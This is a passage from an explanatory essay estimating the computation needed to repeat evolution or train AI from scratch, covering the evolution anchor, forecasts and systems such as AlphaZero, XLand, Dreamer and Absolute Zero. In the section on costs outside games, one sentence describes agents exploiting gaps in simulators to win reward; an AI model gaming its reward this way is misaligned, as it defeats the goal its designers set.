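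The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. All the figures assume the methods of 2020. Only the evolution anchor includes the computation needed to start from nothing. For the others, engineers supply a suitable network and training method, and can use human data.

### What the count leaves out

An earlier estimate, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (2012), was higher. Shulman and Bostrom assumed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, so simulating them all for a billion years would take 3 × 10^44 FLOP. They meant to err on the high side, since most small insects probably have only a few thousand neurons, and insects have existed for less than half that time. Repeating evolution in a year would take between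 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s by their estimate, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron must be. Cotra's total would take 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s over a year, near the bottom of that range.

Neither count includes the world the animals lived in, which a computer would also have to simulate. In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt collected criticisms of the anchor in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* and tried to quantify them. Nuño Sempere, one of the critics, had suggested Minecraft and simulations of the atmosphere as reference points. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for the atmosphere, both negligible beside 10^41.

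However, one game of Minecraft is a small world for 10^21 animals. Giving the environment as much computing power as all the nervous systems would only double the total. Each square metre of the Earth's surface would then have 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, enough for four Minecraft machines on every plot ten metres square, but each worm's share would be only 10,000 FLOP/s. If every worm needed its own Minecraft machine, the total would rise to 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

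Meanderingmoose argues for simulating molecules rather than just neurons, because natural selection changes DNA and acts on whole organisms in their surroundings. The post's estimate assumes one operation per second for every atom in 10^10 people, multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment. It gives the total as 10^70 FLOP, but its factors multiply to 10^60. A real simulation of chemistry would need more than 10^60 FLOP, because atoms interact many times a second.

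These estimates are for copying life on Earth, which is a different task from producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would imitate nature as closely as possible. An artificial environment could test abstract reasoning directly and ignore fast reflexes. Theorem-proving programs already work in environments that contain only symbols and rules.

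Ege Erdil, another critic, based his estimate on energy instead of counting animals or atoms. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules from the Sun each year. By Landauer's principle, that is enough to erase 10^47 bits at the temperature of outer space. Erdil then reduced the number by eleven orders of magnitude, because the Earth is warmer than space, a FLOP erases many bits, living things are far less efficient than the physical limit, and most sunlight contributes nothing to evolution. This leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Scott Alexander's article *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (February 2026) gives 10^45 as the evolution anchor, but Cotra's figure is 10^41.

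Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of the human body or brain and got upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP. These bounds look too low. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, so a billion years of absorbed sunlight would yield 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times their higher bound. They worked part-time for two months and labelled the forum version a draft that might not be fully fact-checked.

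### One lucky planet

All these counts assume that evolution would produce intelligence again. Shulman and Bostrom point out that our own existence is poor evidence for this. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10^1000, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. If the odds were that low, 10^41 operations would almost never be enough.

Philosophers disagree about what we can conclude from the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth. Under the self-indication assumption, a theory gains probability in proportion to the number of observers like us that it predicts. This makes easy evolution overwhelmingly likely, because it would produce far more observers. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were chosen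 at random from all observers. All observers come from planets where intelligence evolved, so we can't infer how hard it was from our own existence alone and have to look at the details of evolution's history.

Some kinds of intelligence evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still developed memory and tool use, as crows and elephants did separately. This suggests that evolving fairly clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems doesn't take extraordinary luck. But nervous systems evolved only once, and so did human-level intelligence.

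The timing of human evolution also provides evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Suppose intelligence requires n "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all in time t is roughly proportional to t^n. On the rare planets where they all occur in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, with the last at about n/(n + 1) of the habitable period. Humans appeared after 4.5 billion years of a period that may last 5 or 6 billion, which fits three to six hard steps. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) allows for the hundreds of millions of years that a step can take to transform the planet, and estimates only two or three.

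Erdil used the hard-steps model to estimate how much the evolution anchor should rise. He took from the economist Robin Hanson a guess that one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that spreads through space. If there are n hard steps, the chance of success grows with time t as t^n, so raising it from 10^-20 to near certainty takes 10^(20/n) times as long. That factor is about 2,000 for six steps, five million for three and ten billion for two. Erdil concluded that the correction was probably no more than six orders of magnitude, whereas Watson's count would imply seven to ten.

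But this correction matters only for steps that a programmer would have to repeat. Watson's best candidates are the kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen and the first complex cells, and computers need neither. Erdil also argues that the abilities behind general intelligence may all have developed in the past 10 million years. Hard steps should be about 300 million years apart, so that period is too short to contain several of them, and the correction may be unnecessary. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose that there were no hard steps and that complex life had to wait until the Earth became suitable for it, though they don't claim to have disproved the older model. On balance, the correction looks small unless the lucky step was the evolution of the neuron.

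### How wasteful was evolution?

Natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence. Much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in contests between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Bigger brains also use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. An animal with a slightly better brain might still die young by accident, which makes survival a noisy test of intelligence. Cotra adds that population sizes depended on how many animals an environment could feed, and were probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

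Engineers could avoid much of this waste, but nobody knows how much computation that would save. Shulman and Bostrom write that the savings "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Saving five orders would reduce Cotra's figure to 10^36 FLOP, which Colossus 2 would take 50 million years to perform. Saving ten would reduce it to 10^31 FLOP, which would take 500 years. Saving twenty-five would leave 10^16 FLOP, which one brain performs in ten seconds. That is implausibly little, so a saving that large could apply only to the higher estimates.

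Even without the worms, repeating evolution would take far too much computation for today's computers. Shulman and Bostrom say that fewer than ten million people were alive at any time before farming. Ten million modern brains, running for the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, would perform about 2 × 10^36 FLOP. This is 50,000 times less than Cotra's total, but Colossus 2 would still need 100 million years to perform it. This estimate also leaves out everything that had to evolve before the split.

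AI systems provide some direct evidence that designers can search much more efficiently than evolution did. Training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP, equivalent to a hundredth of a second of evolution in Cotra's evolution anchor. Training Grok 4 took about 50 seconds' worth. Cotra observes that if AlphaStar's training had been only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. However, AlphaStar learned partly from human games and Grok 4 from human writing, so some of the reduction in computation must come from human knowledge rather than better search, and we can't tell how much from either system.

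Cotra could have lowered the estimate to allow for evolution's inefficiency, but left it at 10^41, partly because it also omits things that might raise it, such as the computation needed to simulate DNA in very simple animals. Marius Hobbhahn, who considers evolutionary methods inefficient, would keep the figure but reduce its weight in the forecast from 10 to 3 per cent.

### A gap of five trillion years

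If X were 10^41 FLOP, present hardware would fall hopelessly short:

10^41 FLOP ÷ 2 × 10^28 FLOP a year = 5 × 10^12 years

Colossus 2 would take more than 300 times the age of the universe to repeat evolution. All the world's AI chips together would need over 100 billion years.

Exponential growth makes the gap look surprisingly small. If computing capacity grew fivefold a year, as the largest training runs have, then after n years one year's work would be 2 × 10^28 × 5^n FLOP. This reaches 10^41 when

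n = ln(5 × 10^12) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 18 years

If better methods also tripled what each operation accomplishes every year, the combined growth would be fifteenfold a year and n would fall to about 11. But neither trend can continue for that long.

Energy is one reason. At 1,700 watts, an H100 performs about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in 40,000 years. Even if chips became 1.4 times more efficient every year for 18 years, the computation would still take as much energy as the Earth absorbs in a century. A computer at the Landauer limit, with today's multiplier circuits, would need only about 5 per cent of the energy absorbed in one year. The laws of physics therefore don't rule out the calculation, but no one knows how to build such a machine.

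The money would run out in less than 18 years. If the cost of training a leading model kept growing 3.5-fold a year for that long, it would be six billion times higher. Starting from $1 billion, the final run would cost tens of thousands of times the world's annual output.

More chips also wouldn't let a computer simulate every generation at the same time, because each generation descends from the one before. A one-year run would have to fit each year of evolution into a twentieth of a second. A shorter history with fewer generations might also work, but then the time saved would come from improving on evolution rather than from faster hardware.

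Hardware forecasts can be too pessimistic, too. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom thought even a century of Moore's law would not be enough to repeat evolution. They assumed that computers would become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, which implies an increase of a little over 100 times by now. Colossus 2 has about 150,000 times the peak speed of the K computer, the fastest machine when they wrote. Much of the difference comes from lower-precision arithmetic and much higher spending. A gap of about 13 orders of magnitude still remains, and neither lower precision nor higher spending can close much more of it.

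### Whether better methods would help

Algorithmic progress is the fall in computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra's estimate relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019. They stopped training each one when it matched the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network, and counted the operations used. The most recent network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, and the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving every two or three years, because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that no system has reached.

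Language models have improved faster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the computation they need fell by a factor of 22,000 in a decade, or about 2.7 a year. But the gain depends heavily on scale, and for models trained with 10^16 FLOP it could be as little as a factor of 20 over the decade. At the scale of 2023's models, 72 per cent of the measured gain, counted in orders of magnitude, came from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word after another. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Averages can therefore make a couple of large discoveries look like steady annual progress, and nothing guarantees another of the same size.

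*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses test scores instead and finds annual gains of four- to eightfold for two families of models, with margins of error from no gain to tenfold. It assumes the same rate at every scale because there isn't enough data to check. The training runs used around 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, so applying their rate of improvement to 10^41 FLOP is a huge extrapolation.

The bigger problem is that all these gains are in learning from human data. Image networks learned from photographs that people had labelled, and language models learned from text. A better way to learn from text may be useless to a machine that has none. Nobody has evolved intelligence from scratch, so nobody has measured how quickly the computation it requires is falling. Cotra's forecast limited the reduction in the evolution anchor from better methods to a factor of 100,000, slightly less than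 the 11-year calculation needs.

### How the forecast fared

Cotra combined her anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms to predict when someone could afford to train transformative AI. Her median estimate was around 2052, which she revised to 2040 in 2022. Alexander thinks the method did well but its headline date is no longer plausible.

He relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because physical computation alone grew 3.6-fold (the matching figure is a coincidence) and methods improved threefold. They had been roughly right about spending and chip prices, but had expected methods to improve by only about 30 per cent a year.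 Over six years, the difference between 3.6 and 10.7 compounds to a factor of about 700. When Crox put Epoch AI's rates into Davidson's model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

A rough calculation with Cotra's anchors gives a similar date. After six years of threefold annual gains in efficiency, 100 days of computation on Colossus 2 equals about 4 × 10^30 FLOP at 2020's efficiency. This is close to her short-horizon anchor of 10^31 FLOP, but about 8,000 times less than her medium-horizon anchor, to which she gave the most weight. At 10.7-fold annual growth, closing that gap would take about four years.

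None of this supports the evolution anchor. Alexander notes that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the medium-horizon anchor, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 could therefore be wrong by many orders of magnitude without much effect on her date.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected Cotra's whole method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected progress to depend on new kinds of algorithm, which a steady rate of improvement couldn't represent. For example, no realistic amount of computing power would have turned the 1960s chatbot Eliza into GPT-3. He also expected advanced AI sooner than Cotra did, partly because researchers would be looking for those new algorithms. Alexander accepts that Yudkowsky was right to think Cotra's forecast was too late, but says that no new kind of algorithm had arrived by early 2026. Instead, he says,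 existing methods improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

One reply to Alexander is that reasoning models were exactly this sort of change, since they improved results by using more computation to answer each question instead of more training. Alexander counts them as a small kink in the trend. The reply's stronger point is about the anchors. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is wrong by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel. It doesn't work if one of the quantities has nothing to do with the answer, and the reply's example is the nematodes. That criticism weakens the evolution anchor much more than the forecast, because almost all of the 10^41 operations took place in worms, and no one has shown that more than a tiny share of them contributed to human intelligence.

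More recent forecasts rely less on biology. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down by a substantial amount. Its main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. The forecast is about systems that learn from an enormous amount of human writing and code, so it could be right even if repeating evolution remained impossible.

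## What have systems that learn from scratch cost, and how much does prior knowledge save?

Repeating evolution would take more computation than any other way of doing without human data. Since 2017, researchers have built several systems that start with random parameters, use no human examples and become very good at something. They published enough detail for rough estimates of the computation each system used. All of them learned in games or game-like simulations, where experience is easy to generate.

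### Go from random moves

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor that started with no knowledge of Go and learned by playing against itself, at first completely at random. After three days, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. After 40 days, it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's best players.

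The three-day run took about five million games, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, the scientific paper on the program. The 40-day run took about 30 million, according to the news report *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*. The program examined 1,600 possible continuations before each move, using a network of about 46 million parameters that it applied at each of the board's 361 points. If games lasted 200 moves on average, the longer run took

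30 × 10^6 games × 200 moves × 1,600 continuations × 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a third of the 10^24 FLOP in a human upbringing, by Carlsmith's central estimate, and it was all used to learn one board game. Colossus 2 could do the same amount of arithmetic in nine minutes.

Training on human games would have saved very little of this. DeepMind trained a similar network to imitate expert moves. The imitating network was stronger at first, but the self-taught one beat it within 24 hours.

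### One method for three games

Later in 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. Their program, AlphaZero, has a network that takes in a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result. A search then explores 800 continuations, concentrating on the moves that look best, and produces improved probabilities π. When the game ends with result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), gradient descent adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

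(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises errors in predicting the result. The second penalises differences between the network's output and the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small. The network therefore learns to match the search, and a better network improves the next search.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It took less than two hours to overtake the best shogi program, and eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The full training runs took nine hours and 44 million games for chess, and 34 hours and 21 million games for Go.

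Each chess move took 40 milliseconds, so 5,000 chips could make about 4 × 10^9 moves in nine hours. With 800 continuations per move and about 3 × 10^9 FLOP for each, the total comes to 10^22 FLOP. The same sum for Go gives 4 × 10^22, mainly because the board is bigger. (The older chips worked with 8-bit whole numbers, so these operations were not strictly floating-point.)

Almost all of that computation went into playing games. Training on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions each took around 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP for chess, a four-hundredth of the computation used to produce the games.

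Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they gave AlphaZero. It had the exact rules, which let the search work out the position after any sequence of moves and recognise the end of a game. The network's inputs and outputs were laid out like the board, with extra inputs for special rules such as castling. DeepMind also used the typical number of legal moves to set how much the program explored, and the typical length of a game to decide when to stop one. The search procedure was built in too, which is partly why Marcus objected to calling such programs blank slates.

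A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned to play without knowing the rules (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). It still practised in software that enforced the rules.

*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong. Only the method was general, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network had no training in Go.

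### A world with hundreds of thousands of games

DeepMind next trained a single agent on a great many tasks. For *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues built XLand, a simulated 3D world in which software generates the landscape, objects and goals. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to see an opponent who is trying to hide. The agent sees the world from its player's viewpoint and receives a reward for every moment its goal is satisfied.

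Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent no useful behaviour here, because most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy for a beginner to learn from. Stooke and colleagues helped the agent in two main ways. They selected tasks on which it did better than random play but had not yet fully succeeded, and they rewarded it for reaching a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged it to interact with its surroundings. With both kinds of help, an agent earned some reward on 84 per cent of test tasks after 16 billion steps.

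The final agent trained on 700,000 different games. It earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve, and it could play hide and seek and capture the flag without having practised either. However, it fell into inescapable chasms, because its training worlds had never contained any, and it could not build several ramps in a row.

Each agent trained on eight of Google's third-generation TPUs and experienced 50,000 steps a second. Together, the eight TPUs have about the peak speed of one H100. According to DeepMind's summary of the project, agents in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps. That would take 46 days and, at 30 per cent utilisation, about 10^21 FLOP. DeepMind trained agents in groups and kept the best, so the whole project used several times more compute.

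The agents received plenty of prior knowledge even though they never saw a person play. People wrote the physics engine, the list of relations used to build goals, and the rule that turned those relations into rewards. The network also had a component designed for goals with alternatives, such as "do this or that", and replacing it with a simpler one reduced performance by around 30 per cent.

XLand's successor, AdA, trained on 64 TPUs for about five weeks, including one week for a smaller agent used as its teacher. This took roughly 7 × 10^21 FLOP. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), AdA was still improving when training ended.

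### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is harder to learn by trial and error because useful rewards come only after long sequences of actions. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. A player has to collect wood, make tools from it, use those to mine stone and iron, make better tools, and then find a diamond deep underground.

DreamerV3 was the first system to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a hand-made sequence of lessons. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues trained it on one Nvidia A100 for nine days in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023, published in Nature in 2025). Every copy they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time. Assuming 30 per cent utilisation, one run took 7 × 10^19 FLOP, which Colossus 2 could perform in about a tenth of a second.

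Dreamer needs less real experience because it learns its own simulator. One network, the world model, learns to predict what will happen after each action. A second network, the actor, practises on these predictions, which run 16 steps ahead, and a third estimates the rewards that would come after that. In tests on other games, larger versions of Dreamer scored higher and needed less experience, so developers can to some extent replace experience with computation.

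Dreamer used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, and Hafner and colleagues did not tune it for Minecraft. But they made the game easier by letting Dreamer craft an item with a single command and break blocks without holding down a key. Dreamer also received a reward for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, so a person had already worked out the intermediate steps.

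OpenAI had reached diamonds about seven months earlier with human help. For *Video PreTraining*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid contractors to record about 2,000 hours of play along with their key presses and mouse movements. One network learned from these recordings to infer which keys a player had pressed in a video. It then labelled 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, and a second network, VPT, learned from them to imitate the players. Reinforcement learning then improved VPT.

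Hafner and colleagues report that VPT used 720 GPUs for nine days. If these were V100s at 30 per cent utilisation, they performed about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, 300 times as much as Dreamer. Using human data therefore seems to have increased the compute needed.

The two systems faced different problems. VPT played through the same interface as a person, dragging items around a crafting grid with a mouse, and its imitation stage taught it many skills unrelated to diamonds. The fairest comparison is within OpenAI's experiment. When Baker and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to a network with random parameters, it earned almost no reward. The pretrained network, after the same reinforcement learning, made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of ten-minute games, a task that takes even longer than finding a diamond.

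So the 300-fold difference is weak evidence of how much human data is worth. Dreamer's simpler set of commands gave it some of what VPT learned from videos. The next version of Dreamer learned from human recordings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) compares it with several other agents that learned from recorded play, including one built on Gemma 3, a Google model with far more pretraining.

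| System | Experience | Hardware | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 30 million games | Google TPUs | 3 × 10^23 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 5,064 TPUs, 9 hours | 10^22 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 5,064 TPUs, 34 hours | 4 × 10^22 |
| XLand, one final agent | 200 billion steps | 8 TPUs, about 46 days | 10^21 |
| AdA | 25 billion steps for its teacher alone | 64 TPUs, 5 weeks | 7 × 10^21 |
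| DreamerV3, Minecraft | 100 million steps | 1 GPU, 9 days | 7 × 10^19 |
| VPT (with human data) | 70,000 hours of video | 720 GPUs, 9 days | 2 × 10^22 |

The largest training run in the table used less than a fifty-thousandth of the 2 × 10^28 FLOP that Colossus 2 can perform in a year. If every skill took as much compute to learn from scratch as superhuman Go, Colossus 2 could do the training for about 60,000 skills a year. Today's hardware is enough for learning from scratch where there is a fast simulator and a clear score.

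### Why the cost rises outside games

Robots have to collect experience in real time, which is much slower than in simulation. Two minutes in XLand take 900 steps, so at 50,000 steps a second an agent trained about 6,700 times faster than real time. Its 200 billion steps would have taken one robot about 850 years. A thousand robots could collect that much experience in ten months, but someone would have to build them, repair them and reset the room after each attempt. Dreamer's 58 days would be much more practical, but that figure is for a modified video game, which is more forgiving than the real world.

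Software can speed up the learner, but it can't speed up a crop, a clinical trial or a customer who takes a week to answer. For such tasks, the number of possible real-world attempts may limit learning from scratch, and faster chips would not increase that number.

Rewards also become rarer and harder to define. The rules of Go always produce a winner, so even a game between two beginners gives a useful result. Nobody can write a similar rule for whether a hospital is run well. Developers can ask people to judge the results, but then the system receives human knowledge through the reward.

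Long tasks make each reward expensive as well. Suppose a network runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, and gets feedback only after a year of simulated work. A million attempts would take

10^6 × 3 × 10^7 s × 10^15 FLOP/s = 3 × 10^28 FLOP

or about 18 months on Colossus 2. AlphaZero needed 44 million attempts at chess. Partial rewards along the way would cut the cost greatly, as they did in Minecraft, but whoever provides them has to know what progress looks like.

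AlphaZero's simulator was also exact, because the rules of chess fully define the game. A simulated factory or cell leaves things out, and an agent that searches hard for reward will find strategies that work only because of those omissions. People have to supply the scientific knowledge needed to build a more accurate simulator. An agent can instead learn the simulator, as Dreamer does, but only with enough real experience.

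### What pretraining saves

The last obstacle is getting the first reward at all. Consider again the task with 40 two-way choices, where an agent that chooses at random needs about 10^12 attempts to get its first reward. If pretraining has taught it to make each choice correctly 90 per cent of the time, it succeeds with probability

0.9^40 ≈ 0.015

or once in 68 attempts. Each choice became less than twice as reliable, but the number of attempts fell by a factor of 16 billion. With 60 choices, the random agent would need a million times more attempts than before, and the pretrained one only eight times more.

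The same example shows when pretraining saves more compute than it uses. If each attempt involves writing 1,000 tokens with the 10^11-parameter model from earlier sections, it takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. Getting a first success by random choice would then take about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 30 times the compute used to pretrain that model. The pretrained model would need about 10^16 FLOP to get its first success.

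A failed attempt also provides very little information when failure is almost certain. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only if both outcomes are equally likely. An attempt yields about a tenth of a bit on average at a success rate of 1.5 per cent, and 4 × 10^-11 of a bit at one in 10^12. Pretraining on text avoids this problem because the network gets a correction after every token, even when it is nowhere near a right answer.

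Human games would have saved AlphaGo Zero less than a day, because self-play gives a beginner plenty of rewards from the start. VPT needed human videos to succeed, because a beginner playing Minecraft through a normal mouse and keyboard gets almost no rewards.

XLand shows that an agent can get the head start from its own training instead of from people. Stooke and colleagues gave the trained agent 30 minutes of further practice on each of several new tasks, which raised its score from 39 to 77 per cent of the maximum conceivable. An agent that started from scratch and had the same 30 minutes reached 9 per cent and scored nothing on most of the tasks. The trained agent's advantage came from earlier experience in simulation, about 2,000 times as much as the extra practice gave it. A learner that starts from nothing can therefore reuse its early training in everything it learns later. The difficulty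 is completing that early training in a world richer than XLand.

### "Zero" systems that start from one

Some recent language models have "zero" in their names, which makes them sound like successors to AlphaZero. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a model that improves at mathematics and programming without any human-written problems or answers. The model invents small programming exercises, each with a program, an input and an output. It then hides one of the three and tries to recover it, and a Python interpreter runs the code to check the result. The model gets a higher reward for inventing exercises that it can solve only some of the time.

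The method raised the main model's average score on tests of mathematics and code by around 10 percentage points. This model, with about 7 billion parameters, also outscored similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

However, the "zero data" applies only to this last stage. The system starts from Qwen2.5, a family of models that Alibaba pretrained on up to 18 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D rule puts the pretraining computation for a model of this size at about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice that of AlphaGo Zero's whole 40-day run. The starting model could already write Python and had been trained on a lot of mathematics.

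With random parameters, the model would almost never have written a usable program to practise on. Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so a network choosing tokens at random would write a given 20-token program about once in 10^103 attempts. Many different programs would do, but far too few to offset those odds. The gains grew with the size of the starting model, from about 6 points at 3 billion parameters to 13 points at 14 billion, which suggests that the method relies on abilities that pretraining already produced.

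DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, also began as a pretrained model, which had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It then learned to reason through reinforcement learning without human examples of reasoning, and its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 per cent. Both systems are good evidence that models can teach themselves a lot after pretraining, but they aren't evidence about learning from scratch.

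### New results from old knowledge

After 2026, it is much harder to argue that a model trained on human knowledge might never get beyond it. That worry was reasonable while language models mostly repeated familiar facts.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, which a computer can search for by brute force, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

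These results show that training on human writing does not limit a model to what humans have written. But they come from mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof as reliably as it can score a game of Go, so they do not show that models can make discoveries where nobody can check the answer.

The ARC-AGI-3 test measures something closer to learning from scratch. It puts an AI into small interactive environments without instructions, and the AI must work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent with the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with that setup and 100 per cent with one adapted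 to OpenAI's models.

Developers may well have trained their models on similar puzzles, which would make the environments more familiar than they look. Even so, a pretrained model can now work out a new game while playing it, whereas Dreamer needed 100 million steps to learn one. Knowledge from human text evidently also helps with subjects the text doesn't cover.

These models all began with human data, so their results don't bear directly on premise 1. But they do weaken the practical case for starting from scratch. If the aim is to build a machine that discovers new things, starting with human data is cheaper and is already producing such machines.

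### Silver's bet

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, is trying to build an AI that learns from scratch. He left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company whose goal is a "superlearner", which he has described as "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round of any European company, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

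Silver's main reason is that human knowledge limits a system that depends on it. His favourite example is the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee, which expert commentators took for a mistake but which turned out to be key to winning. Kahn explains that this raises a worry about language models, because developers often use human ratings to decide which answers to reinforce, and human raters would have marked that move down.

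The example is weaker than it looks, because AlphaGo found the move even though it had started with human games. It could do so because its score came from the rules of Go rather than an expert's opinion. Developers of language models now do the same wherever they can, by rewarding answers that pass a proof checker or software tests.

Silver and Richard Sutton, another pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a broader case for learning from experience in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that developers have used up most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong model, and that future systems should learn from long streams of their own experience. Rewards should come from the world, such as a person's heart rate or the result of an experiment, instead of a rater's guess about what will work. They also doubt that human ways of thinking are the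 best ones. A machine that had learned to imitate people a few thousand years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and it could only have found a better explanation by testing its ideas.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems that first learned from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. This supports learning from experience, but it isn't evidence for leaving out the human proofs.

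Sutton had already objected to relying on human knowledge in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), where he argued that researchers keep building their own understanding into AI, and that general methods that make better use of computation keep overtaking that approach. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab. *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview summary by the venture firm Sequoia Capital, reports his view that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

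Silver and Sutton seem to differ on where the experience should come from. *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Silver plans to have agents learn in simulated worlds. Sutton's "big world hypothesis" is that reality is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so any approximation needs constant updating. If he is right, agents trained in Silver's simulations would still have much to learn outside them. Simulations that are good enough, however, would give Silver the thousandfold speed-ups that made AlphaZero and XLand possible.

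Ineffable has arranged access to up-to-date hardware. Nvidia, which sells the chips and has reportedly invested in the company, is working with it on systems for large-scale reinforcement learning, starting with Grace Blackwell machines and moving to the newer Vera Rubin. In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply Vera Rubin GPUs, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia says this kind of learning puts more pressure on memory and on the connections between chips than pretraining does, because the system has to act, observe, score and update in a tight loop.

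At $2.50 an hour for an H100 running at 40 per cent utilisation, the $1.1 billion would buy about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is slightly more than was used to train Grok 4, and about 2,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. Cotra's estimate for training a brain-sized network with quick feedback is 10^31 FLOP, more than 15,000 times what the money would buy, though newer chips and better methods would narrow the gap.

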